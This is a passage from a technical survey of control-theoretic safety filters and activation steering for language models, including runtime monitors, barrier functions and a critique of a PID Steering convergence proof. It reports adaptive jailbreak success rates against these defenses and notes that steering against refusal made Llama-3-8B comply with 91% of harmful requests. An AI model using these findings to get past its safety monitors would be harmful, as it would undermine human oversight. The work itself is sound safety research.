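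Results on standard attacks were nevertheless very good. Averaged over nine attacks designed to elicit harmful answers, the success rate fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9b. The tenth attack, which the barrier had not seen in training, adapts to the defended model. Its success rate fell from 74% to 20% on Ministral but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%.

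Another approach changes only the first token's vector and relies on attention to carry the effect to the last token. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which treats the layers as a continuous flow, proves that under mild assumptions any function can serve as a barrier for such a controller. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the result as holding for almost every choice of the model's weights. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that "almost every" applies to each state separately. A given trained model could still be an exception at some states, so someone has to check it over the region of interest.

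Singh and colleagues' filter is designed to keep the toxicity score a set distance below its threshold. Because a push on the first token changes only the rate at which the last token's vector moves, the filter has to use the model's equations to predict how the score will change. They tested it on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. None of 150 runs crossed the threshold, but 1.3% came closer than the margin allows. They consider it plausible that this happened because the program updates the push at intervals, while the theorem assumes that it changes continuously. They claim guarantees only for the mathematical model and the score, not for the behaviour of a deployed language model.

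### Monitors derived from a proved model

Teuber and colleagues' control envelope, which lists the accelerations that keep a car safe, can also work at run time. The ModelPlex method converts a proved model of this kind into a formula that a program can evaluate at each step. If the controller's chosen action satisfies the formula, the car carries it out; otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) built such a monitor for a neural network that drives on a simulated motorway.

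For a car following another, the formula compares where they would stop. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second, both brake at 5 m/s², each is 5 metres long, and the controller acts once a second. If the rear car accelerates at 5 m/s² for a second and then brakes, it travels 22.5 + 62.5 = 85 metres. The front car brakes at once and travels 40 metres. The rear car may accelerate only if it starts more than 50 metres behind, counting the car's length. It may hold its speed if it starts more than 25 metres behind. At 40 metres, the monitor would let it hold its speed but not accelerate.

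The experiment also shows that a controller can pass many tests and still be unsafe. The network drove 1,000 simulations without a crash. A verifier then found 14,917 regions of states in which the network's choice violated the formula, and sampling from those regions produced 538 crashes. The original simulations had not exposed the problem because the other cars rarely braked. When Prebet and colleagues made those cars brake more often, the network crashed in 99.6% of runs without the monitor and in none with it.

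The monitor made driving slightly worse in ordinary traffic, lowering the network's average reward from 17.6 to 16.7. An alternative called *shielding*, which removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, avoided this loss.

A monitor of this kind is reliable only to the extent that its model is accurate. In tests of a second network, the verifier's counterexamples led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. In 181 of them, contrary to the proof, braking would not have prevented the crash. The proof assumes continuous motion, while the simulator advances in short time steps, and the length of the step determines whether some crashes occur.

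### When no allowed correction exists

The methods differ most in what they do when the controller has no good option.

| Method | What it checks | What it assumes about the next step | If no allowed correction exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | The probe's score at each layer | Nothing | Cannot happen if w is nonzero |
| CBF-LLM | The classifier's score for each candidate text | Only that the token joins the text | The published algorithm has no branch for it |
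| ODESteer | The direction in which the barrier rises | Nothing, so later layers are outside the guarantee | Steering has no direction where the gradient is zero |
| BarrierSteer | The learned barrier at each token | Straight-line movement over one token | Arises where the barrier's gradient is zero |
| First-token filter | Where the score is heading | The layers follow a known continuous model | The filter marks its certificate as unavailable |
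| ModelPlex | Whether the proved model permits the action | The cars move as in the model | Braking, which the proof shows to be safe |

LiSeCo can always give the hidden state the score the developer wants, because it can set that state to any vector and some vector has that score. But the model may not be able to produce sensible text from that vector.

In CBF-LLM, the filter checks tokens from most to least likely until it finds 30 allowed ones. If the vocabulary contains fewer than 30 allowed tokens, the published loop never reaches its stopping condition. The search was already long with γ = 1, where the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens for each text of up to 30 tokens. A test suite of easy prompts would not reveal that the loop lacks a branch for having too few allowed tokens.

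Skifstad and colleagues call both CBF-LLM and ODESteer reactive, whereas their own controller plans across layers. A filter that looks one token ahead can approve every token and still reach a text with no allowed continuation. Miyaoka and Inoue's later version examines three tokens at a time, which helps with sentences that improve as they go on but only delays reaching such a text.

ModelPlex avoids the problem because its proof also covers the backup controller. As long as the monitor has approved every action so far, braking is still safe. The equivalent for text is to stop writing. Since CBF-LLM's condition ensures that the text so far has an acceptable score, the program could end the text there. Miyaoka and Inoue reject stopping as a general method because it wastes the model's abilities, but that objection is weaker when stopping is only a last resort.

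### Evidence that would tie a score to behaviour

All these methods guarantee something about a score or a model. A claim about behaviour also requires evidence that a state with an acceptable score leads to acceptable text.

The best evidence would be a bound on the error. Singh and colleagues use one when they substitute a smooth approximation for a classifier their mathematics can't handle. If the two scores never differ by more than η, keeping the approximate score below some limit keeps the original below that limit plus η. In LiSeCo, if the probe's score were never more than 0.05 below the true probability of toxic text, a threshold of p = 0.1 would cap that probability at 0.15. But the bound has to hold for every state the controller can create. When both scores come from neural networks, a verifier could in principle prove the bound for a small region of states. No formula exists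 for what people would judge toxic, so the probe's score can be compared with human judgments only on samples.

The probe should be tested on texts from the steered model, because its accuracy on ordinary comments leaves out the states that matter most. The actual values of its scores should also be checked, since a rank correlation measures only whether two scores put texts in the same order. If every probe score were a tenth of the true probability, the correlation would be 1, yet a limit of 0.1 would exclude nothing. The useful number is the share of toxic texts among those that met the limit, as judged by people or by a classifier not used to train the probe, with an upper bound from the previous section.

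The developer should also compare the correction with a push of the same length in a random direction. If the random push lowers toxicity as much, the probe's direction does not explain the drop, and the text may be breaking down, as Mistral's did. Cheng and colleagues compared LiSeCo with instruction-tuned models and a fixed steering vector, but not with random pushes.

A sample can bound the rate of toxic text directly, but the limit on the score holds on every prompt, including those nobody has tried. The link between score and text is not guaranteed to hold on all of them, and new kinds of prompts can weaken it while every score stays below p. Attackers will look for such prompts, and on Gemma the adaptive attack still found them more than half the time.

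## Whether passed tests say anything about untested states

Every test suite leaves almost all states untested, so its value depends on whether the results carry over to them. The results of load tests on a bridge do carry over. If the deck sags 10 millimetres under 20 tonnes and 20 under 40, nobody expects it to collapse under 30. Rushby (1993), in a report for NASA on aircraft software, argued that software is different because its state changes in discrete jumps. A program can treat the input 30 quite differently from 29 and 31, which leaves "little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones". The bridge comparison comes from *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), which summarizes Rushby's argument in order to answer it.

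Böhme answers that some statistical methods don't need continuity. After n random tests, the chance that the next one shows a new kind of behaviour is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 runs include five such kinds, the chance is about 0.5%. Like the 3/n rule, this estimate bounds how often new behaviour occurs but can't rule it out. Böhme adds that typical programs don't resemble critics' invented counterexamples, in which a branch almost never runs. The example map is a counterexample of this kind.

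*Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, disputes Rushby's premise, arguing that testing works in practice because programmers prefer functions that treat similar inputs similarly. It introduces a method by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman that can prove that some programs have this property, including ones that sort lists or find shortest paths.

### Continuity is not enough

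A language model's layers resemble the bridge because they consist of matrix multiplications, sums and other continuous functions, so a small enough change in one hidden state causes only a small change in the next. Choosing tokens is more like Rushby's software, since a tiny change in the token scores can switch the chosen token, and the two texts may have little in common after that. A controller can also add jumps. LiSeCo's push shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary, but a controller that adds a fixed push whenever a score exceeds 0.1 applies the full push at 0.101 and none at 0.099.

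The example map has no jumps either, and the 41 tests still missed its trap. Continuity guarantees that states close enough to a tested state behave similarly, but it doesn't determine how close they must be. Bridge engineers also know how stiff steel is, so they can calculate how much the deck's sag could change between two tested loads. For a function, the corresponding number is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input over a region.

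### When a grid of tests becomes a proof

Let h(x) = |x| − |g(x)|, the amount by which one step of the loop reduces the error. Suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L and that a programmer tests a grid of states with spacing s. Every state x in the region is within s/2 of some grid point x₀, so

h(x) ≥ h(x₀) − Ls/2.

If h(x₀) is greater than Ls/2 at every grid point, then h(x) is positive everywhere in the region. A finite set of tests has then proved that the error shrinks from every state in the region, including the untested ones.

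For a loop that halves the error everywhere, h(x) = 0.5|x| and L = 0.5. With a spacing of 0.1, the margin h must exceed 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and it is at least 0.05 at every grid point except zero. The first steps of the 41 test runs therefore prove that the error shrinks from every state between 0.05 and 2 in size.

The example map has the same margins at those 41 points, but its constant is 52.5, because between 1.03 and 1.04, g rises by 0.535 while x rises by 0.01, so h falls by 0.525. The margin would have to exceed 0.05 × 52.5 = 2.625, but the largest margin on the grid is 1, so the tests don't prove that the condition holds everywhere between the grid points. Near x = 1, where the margin is about 0.5, the spacing would have to be below about 0.019 to prove this. A grid that fine has at least two points between 1.03 and 1.07, and at least one of them fails the condition.

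The two loops gave identical results in all 41 tests, but those results amount to a proof for only one of them. The difference is due to a number that the tests did not measure.

The grid point at zero fails for both loops because h(0) = 0. Near the target, the margin shrinks while the allowance Ls/2 stays the same. At x = 0.01 the example map's margin is 0.005, so the spacing would have to be below 0.0002 for the check to pass. Halving the distance from zero halves the largest spacing that works, so no finite grid can cover every state up to the target. As with a verifier, a small neighbourhood of zero needs a separate proof. For the example map, one line of algebra is enough because g(x) = 0.5x near zero. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) similarly covers the inner region with an analytical bound and the rest with an automatic solver.

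Control engineers have extended the argument. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) allows for jumps by requiring a margin large enough to cover them as well. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies the argument to connected systems that respond with a delay. According to *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025), the argument works even when the system's equations are unknown, as long as a Lipschitz bound is available.

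### Counting points in 2,304 dimensions

A hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 entries. A test grid with 100 points along each axis would have 100²³⁰⁴ = 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ points. In d dimensions, a state can be as far as s√d/2 from the nearest point of a grid with spacing s. That is 24 spacings here, compared with half a spacing in one dimension.

However the test points are arranged, covering even a slightly larger region than one test covers takes too many tests. Suppose each test proves the claim for all states within a distance r. In 2304 dimensions, a ball with a radius 10% larger than r has 1.1²³⁰⁴ times the volume, so covering it takes more than 10⁹⁵ tests.

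Far fewer tests would be needed if the states that occur in use all lay on a known surface with few dimensions. With three dimensions and 100 points along each, a million tests would be enough. But this would first require a proof that the closed loop stays on that surface.

The Lipschitz constant is a second obstacle. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that self-attention has no Lipschitz constant over the whole space, because the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the inputs grow. Bounds exist only for limited regions, and exact constants are hard to compute even there, so researchers often bound each part of the network and multiply the results. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 2, the product is about 4.3 billion.

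Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can give a number far higher than the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return the original vector and so have a constant of 1.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz bound low during training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. If K bounds the closed loop, then 1 + K bounds h, so a bound of this size would make the grid argument useless even in one dimension. The true constant may be much smaller.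 The largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case, but a proof can use only a bound that someone has established.

### Why an estimated constant doesn't close the gap

Measuring the constant from the tests instead can lead to a false conclusion. In the 41 tests of the example map, h changes by 0.05 between neighbouring grid points 0.1 apart, which gives an estimate of L = 0.5. With that value, the grid argument implies that the error shrinks from every state between 0.05 and 2, but it doesn't shrink from 1.05.

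A sample can only show that the constant is at least as large as the largest ratio observed, but the proof requires an upper bound. Measuring the slope at random points has the same problem. The steep stretches cover 0.5% of the interval, so 100 random points miss them about 60% of the time, as often as 100 random starts miss the trap. A trap between two tests with comfortable margins must have steep sides, so a sample that misses the trap will often miss the steep sides too.

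*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which concerns power supplies for electric railways, states the grid condition with an "estimated Lipschitz constant" and then uses the estimate in a proof as if it were a true bound. The guarantee holds only if the estimate isn't too low. A later section examines a guarantee for steered language models that has the same problem. Estimates are more useful for showing that a grid is too coarse. If a programmer measures a slope of 52.5 anywhere, a spacing of 0.1 is too coarse for this argument.

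### Line, branch and neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, meaning how much of the program the tests exercised. Suppose a controller pushes the hidden state if the current layer is in the controlled range and either the probe's score is above a limit or a user has switched on an override.

| Test | Score above limit | Override on | Layer in range | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
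| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

*Line coverage* requires every line to run, and test 1 alone can achieve this. *Branch coverage* requires each decision to come out both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the score, tests 2 and 3 for the override, and tests 1 and 4 for the layer. A program that didn't check the layer would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that avionics guidance uses MC/DC for the most critical software.

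Code coverage measures work for the controller's own code but show almost nothing about the network. A layer's code multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, and the same lines run whatever the numbers are, so one prompt can be enough to run every line. Replacing the trained weights with random ones would not change line coverage.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage can differ between test suites that have the same line coverage. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on which of three networks was tested.

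Tests with high neuron coverage can still miss a trap. The example map is a network with four ReLU neurons. All four are off at x = 1.0 and on at x = 1.1, so two of the 41 tests together put every neuron in both states. The trap appears when the first two neurons are on and the last two are off. A suite that had to produce all five on/off combinations that occur in this map would have found it. But 1,000 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

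In early studies, mostly of image classifiers, researchers became increasingly sceptical of neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues observed that a few inputs could reach 100% neuron coverage and proposed stricter measures modelled on MC/DC. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial inputs rather than from coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that increasing coverage produced test suites that detected fewer defects. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones.

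The most relevant evidence for language models is in *Antidote or Placebo?*, where Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers. At a low threshold, 5,000 ordinary texts already activated 96.6% of the neurons in Llama-2 and all of those in BERT, an older Google model. The researchers then added texts with harmless alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", and texts with alterations that changed the model's answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detected errors, the second kind should have raised coverage much more than the first.

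On average, the harmful changes raised neuron coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In models that generate text one token at a time, the measure of how often neurons go outside the range seen in training rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. The measures were better at detecting variety, since coverage rose with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance of categories in 30. A programmer can therefore use neuron coverage to detect test prompts that are too much alike, but high coverage is not evidence that untested states are safe.

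### States that no prompt produces

Tests run with the controller switched off can miss the states it produces when switched on, even if the prompts are varied. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that a text prompt can produce in the unsteered model.

Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so a model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many of them. The states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of these points is very unlikely to land exactly on another. To make this precise, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the steered state and the state from another prompt as a function of the model's weights. For networks with smooth activation functions, this function is *analytic*, which means that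 a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, so the probability of an exact match under random initial weights is zero, and it remains zero after ordinary training.

The result covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, as a difference between averages. Even with a vector chosen to force a match at one token, the states would almost surely differ at the next.

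Mishra and colleagues also searched three small models for prompts that reproduce steered states. They used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that reproduces the recorded hidden state. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Mishra and colleagues then put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a harmful request. With 32 or more, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the theorem.

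The theorem shows little about behaviour, because adding a random vector of length 10⁻⁹ would also produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, yet would hardly ever affect what the network does. Whether results from unsteered prompts carry over depends on how far the push moves the state and how quickly the network's behaviour can change over that distance, which is the Lipschitz question again. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. The theorem also assumes a fixed vector added at every token, so it doesn't directly cover a closed-loop push. Nor does it cover models with *quantized* weights, which store each number in only a few bits, though one experiment with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

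In another experiment, they gave 572 harmful requests to a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist tampering with its hidden states. It complied with none of them, even when they forced its answer to begin with "Here". When they steered it against refusal, it complied with 91%. The results without steering suggest that the unsteered model would comply with fewer than about 0.5% of similar requests, but they don't show how the model would behave under steering.

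Passing tests without steering doesn't show how the model behaves with it, so a steering controller's test suite has to run with the controller on, at every strength and layer that users can select. Unsteered runs are still useful for comparison and for confirming that a gain of zero changes nothing. Conversely, Mishra and colleagues stress that a failure under steering doesn't show that an ordinary user could cause it with a prompt.

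### Evidence that would settle the point for one network

A single counterexample disproves a claim about every state. Proving the claim from passed tests requires a region that contains every state the closed loop can enter, including those the controller creates, and a bound on how quickly the margin can change within that region. The bound must be derived from the weights, not estimated from samples. The tests then prove the claim if the tested states are close enough together, given the margins measured at them.

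Using one constant for the whole region usually requires a finer grid than some parts of it need. The example map's constant is 52.5 overall but only 0.5 between 1.07 and 2, where the 0.1 grid is fine enough. The verifiers described earlier therefore calculate a separate bound for each box and split only the boxes where the bound is too loose. They cannot yet do this for a useful region of a large model's hidden states.

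Tests have a better chance of proving narrower claims. Suppose the claim is that a probe's reading at the last layer stays below a limit for one prompt at every steering strength from 0 to 10. The hidden state still has thousands of entries, but only the steering strength varies, so the grid of tests has one dimension. If the weights guarantee that the reading changes by at most 20 per unit of strength, and the reading is at least 0.5 below the limit in every test, then about 200 runs spaced just under 0.05 apart would prove the claim for all the strengths in between. They would prove nothing about a second prompt, and if the bound were 10²⁶⁴ instead of 20, even this claim would take too many runs to prove.

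## Whether convergence theorems hold for steered language models

A convergence proof would cover the states that no test has tried, and one steering method for language models, PID Steering, comes with such a proof. Nguyen and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and named it after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that are standard in industry. According to their theorem, the method cancels a persistent error that simpler steering leaves. The theorem is false without an extra assumption, and even with one it guarantees little for a network of a few dozen layers.

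### An equation for the average error

The method starts from pairs of prompts, one with the desired property and one without. At layer k, a pair's error is the hidden state of the desirable prompt minus that of the undesirable one, and ē(k) is the average over all pairs. The controller adds the same push u(k) to the hidden state of every undesirable prompt. Nguyen and colleagues derive

ē(k+1) = Ā(k)ē(k) − Ā(k)u(k) + w(k).

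Ā(k) is the average of the layer's Jacobians at the desirable prompts' hidden states. The disturbance w(k) contains what the averages leave out, such as differences between prompts and the curvature that a linear approximation omits.

The push has three terms:

u(k) = Kp ē(k) + Ki s(k) + Kd (ē(k) − ē(k−1)),

where s(k) is the sum of the average errors at all earlier layers. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the accumulated error, and the derivative term to the latest change. Adding an ordinary steering vector, the difference between two averages, amounts to using the proportional term alone.

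If the hidden state has one entry and the layers pass errors on unchanged, Ā is the number a = 1. With Kp = 0.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.1, proportional control gives e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 0.1. The error settles at 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. It can't settle at zero, because the controller's push would then also be zero and nothing would cancel the disturbance.

An integral term with Ki = 0.1 solves this. The sum s grows while the error is positive. When s reaches 1, the integral push is 0.1, which cancels the disturbance, so the error can then stay at zero.

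The drawback is that the error overshoots zero. If the error starts at 1, the next three errors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, so the sum of the errors, s, reaches 1.99. To bring s back down to 1, the controller needs negative errors that add up to −0.99. The error falls to −0.16 at layer 7 before it recovers.

Nguyen and colleagues add the derivative term to reduce this overshoot and state a theorem that it does. Their proof compares the next error with and without the term, starting from the same current error and the same s, but when the two controllers run separately, both values soon differ between them. With a = 1, Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.05, no disturbance and an initial error of 1, adding Kd = 0.1 raises the overshoot slightly, from 0.148 to 0.150 (counting the first change in error as zero). The derivative term may often help, but the proof doesn't establish that it always does.

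### The stability condition and a layer that reverses the error

The guarantee for proportional control is sound, given the error equation. If Ā(k)(1 − Kp) never stretches an error by more than a factor q below 1, and no disturbance is larger than W, then

‖ē(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ‖ē(0)‖ + W/(1 − q).

This is input-to-state stability, which means the initial error dies away and the remaining error is proportional to the disturbance. The bound holds even if every layer has a different Jacobian.

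For proportional and integral control together, Nguyen and colleagues require q + Mh < 1, where

- M is an upper limit on how much Ā(k) can stretch any error, at any layer
- q is the same limit for Ā(k)(1 − Kp), which is what the proportional term leaves
- h is the size of Ki, without its sign.

In the example above, M = 1, q = 0.5 and h = 0.1, so the sum is 0.6 and the condition holds. The theorem then implies that the loop is input-to-state stable and that the integral term exactly cancels the part of the disturbance that a push can reach.

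Now suppose that each layer halves the error and reverses its sign, so a = −0.5. With the same gains, M = 0.5 and q = 0.25, and q + Mh = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. The condition holds more comfortably than before. But the error and the sum now follow

e(k+1) = −0.25e(k) + 0.05s(k) + w(k) and s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k).

The matrix of this system has an eigenvalue of about 1.039, so part of the error grows by 3.9% at every layer. In the table, each loop starts with an error of 1 and receives a disturbance of 0.1 at every layer.

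| Layer | a = 1, proportional | a = 1, with integral | a = −0.5, proportional | a = −0.5, with integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

When a is negative, a positive sum produces a push that should lower the error, but the layer reverses the push, so the error rises and the sum grows further. The same happens for every negative a and every positive Ki, however small. The eigenvalues solve

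λ² − (1 + a(1 − Kp))λ + a(1 − Kp) + aKi = 0.

At λ = 1 the left side equals aKi, which is negative, and for large λ it is positive, so some eigenvalue is greater than 1. Adding a derivative term can't fix this, because the left side of the new equation also equals aKi at λ = 1.

The appendix containing the proof assumes bounded Jacobians, bounded disturbances and constant gains, but nothing in it rules out a negative a. The preprint's proof also contains a sign mistake. It bounds the sizes of the error and the sum, which leads to the equation (λ − q)(λ − 1) − Mh = 0. The constant term in the expanded equation should be q − Mh, but the preprint has q + Mh. With the correct sign, one root is above 1 for any positive h, so these bounds can't prove stability for any loop that has an integral term. An integral term works only if its push has the right sign, and the bounds don't take signs into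 account.

The condition q + Mh < 1 still guarantees convergence for simple systems in which a is a positive number that is the same at every layer and Ki is positive. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about sign. The misprinted equation is the correct one for a layer in these systems when a = M and Kp is no greater than 1.

Later in the appendix, Nguyen and colleagues report that the average Jacobian does not reverse the initial error direction in their experiments, and they use this to analyse overshoot. This result covers only one direction, and a layer could preserve errors there while reversing them in one of the thousands of others. Reversal is less likely in a network whose layers add to their input, but it is still possible.

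### What a steady state means in 32 layers

"Settles" and "steady state" describe a loop that repeats the same step indefinitely. A language model stops after a few dozen layers, and its Jacobian and disturbance differ at each layer. Nguyen and colleagues partly acknowledge this by stating that the error vanishes only if Ā and w approach constant values and a push can counteract the whole disturbance. If Ā and w keep changing from layer to layer, those changes act as a further disturbance.

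For the first example, with a = 1 and Kp = 0.5, the error after the last layer is

w(last) + 0.5 w(one earlier) + 0.25 w(two earlier) + …,

plus a negligible remnant of the initial error. The last four layers account for about 94% of the total weight. An error of 0.2 is simply this sum when every disturbance is 0.1.

With the integral term, the weights become 1, 0.5, 0.15, −0.075, −0.20 and so on. Over many layers they add up to zero, so a constant disturbance has no lasting effect. The controller is effectively using the disturbances at earlier layers to predict the later ones, and the integral term can increase the error if they are poor predictors. For example, suppose both loops have settled and the disturbance switches from 0.1 to −0.1 with four layers left. The final error is −0.175 with proportional control alone and −0.315 with the integral term added.

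Instability also matters less over a short run than over a long one. With a = −0.5 and no disturbance, the unstable loop reduces an initial error of 1 to about 0.1 by layer 32, because the growing part of the error starts small. By layer 150, the error would be nearly 9.

Using the condition also requires values for M and q. For Kp = 1, Nguyen and colleagues give allowed ranges for Ki of −0.23 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and −0.1355 to 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. Since q is zero when Kp = 1, these ranges imply that M is about 4.3 and 7.4 respectively, but the paper doesn't explain where these values come from. The sign problem also affects the negative half of each range. With a = 1, Kp = 1 and Ki = −0.1, for example, the loop has an eigenvalue of 1.09 and diverges.

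If M is 7.4, the proportional gain must lie between about 0.86 and 1.14 for the guarantee to apply. The toxicity experiments on Gemma-2-2B also included Kp = 0, which makes q equal to 7.4. At that setting too, toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05. The method can therefore work where the theorem gives no guarantee, so low toxicity is not evidence that the theorem's conditions hold.

Nguyen and colleagues' treatment of curvature is circular. They argue that the terms the linear approximation leaves out stay bounded because the controller keeps the errors bounded, but their proof that the errors stay bounded assumes a bounded disturbance. Suppose the error follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + e(k)². The linear part alone would halve the error at every layer. With the squared term, an initial error of 0.4 shrinks to zero, but an initial error of 0.6 grows without limit. A valid argument would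 have to show that the initial error is small enough for the layers in question. Skifstad and colleagues keep the curvature term explicit in their bound for a different controller, which applies to the error at each of finitely many layers instead of in the limit.

This analysis concerns the average prompt. The open-loop objection by Skifstad and colleagues matters for individual prompts, because every prompt gets the same precomputed push u. If every prompt also has the same a, subtracting the average equation from a single prompt's equation removes u. The prompt's deviation from the average is then multiplied by a at each layer, whatever the gains. With a = 1, a deviation of 0.3 is still 0.3 at the last layer, and with a = 1.1 it grows 21-fold over 32 layers, even if the average error goes to zero.

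### Error curves and toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues plotted the error in two models, a 150-layer version of Llama 3 with random weights and the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The curves have the shapes the theory predicts, including the offset and the overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

However, the curves show only the component of the average error along its initial direction. If the error started at (1, 0) and later became (0, 5), the curve would be at zero even though the error had grown fivefold. A steady state is also easier to find in a random 150-layer network than in the models people use, because the random network is several times deeper and its layers have not been trained to perform different functions.

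The practical results come from 1,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead models to write something toxic. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic. Nguyen and colleagues built PID Steering on Mean-AcT, an earlier method that they interpret as proportional control. Skifstad and colleagues added the online version, which computes its error from the current prompt's hidden state.

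| Runs | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID Steering | Online PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Gemma-2-2B | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 | – |
| Original, Llama-3-8B | 5.80 | 1.21 | 0.72 | – |
| Later group, Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Later group, Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Later group, Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 |

Two groups obtained large reductions on Gemma and Llama. But the theorem concerns what the integral term adds to proportional control, so the relevant comparison is between PID Steering and Mean-AcT. In the original runs, PID Steering was better by 0.17 and 0.49 percentage points, and the spread between runs was 0.2 to 0.5 points. In the later runs, it was worse on Gemma and about equal on Llama.

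The measured toxicity rate also depends on the judge. When a language model, rather than the classifier, judged the original texts, PID Steering's rates were 2.90% on Gemma and 4.36% on Llama. These are about six times the classifier's figures but still far below the unsteered rates of 13.42% and 15.00%.

On Qwen-2.5-14B, PID Steering had no measurable effect, even though Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method. The online version worked, which suggests that feedback from the current prompt matters, but the absence of feedback can't be the whole explanation. The online version also uses a different target, and a fixed steering vector, which has no feedback, reduced toxicity on Qwen to 0.16%, although it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 79% to 61%.

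Skifstad and colleagues also measured truthfulness, using a score that combines true and informative answers. On Qwen, PID Steering left the score almost unchanged, at 53.3 against 53.2, while the online version reached 61.5. Their table lists identical PID Steering scores for Gemma and Llama, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

### Loops over denoising steps and tokens

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, state the missing assumption about sign in their analysis of a similar loop. They work with masked diffusion language models, which begin with a blank answer and predict all the missing tokens again at each of a series of steps, fixing a few tokens at a time. Their controller reads pₜ, the probability of a chosen answer, after each step and sets the steering strength αₜ for the next one. Near an operating point they assume

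pₜ = γpₜ₋₁ + bαₜ + d,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the previous probability carries over, b is the effect of steering, and d is a constant drift. They assume that b is positive, on the grounds that the steering direction was chosen to raise this probability.

The loop with proportional and integral terms is then stable exactly when

|γ − bKp| < 1 and 0 < bKi < 2(1 + γ) − 2bKp.

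The inequality 0 < bKi excludes the case in which the PID Steering theorem fails. The condition on the gains here is both necessary and sufficient, so gains outside the range are certain to fail in the linear model. Because the controller measures pₜ during the run, the result applies to the current prompt rather than to an average.

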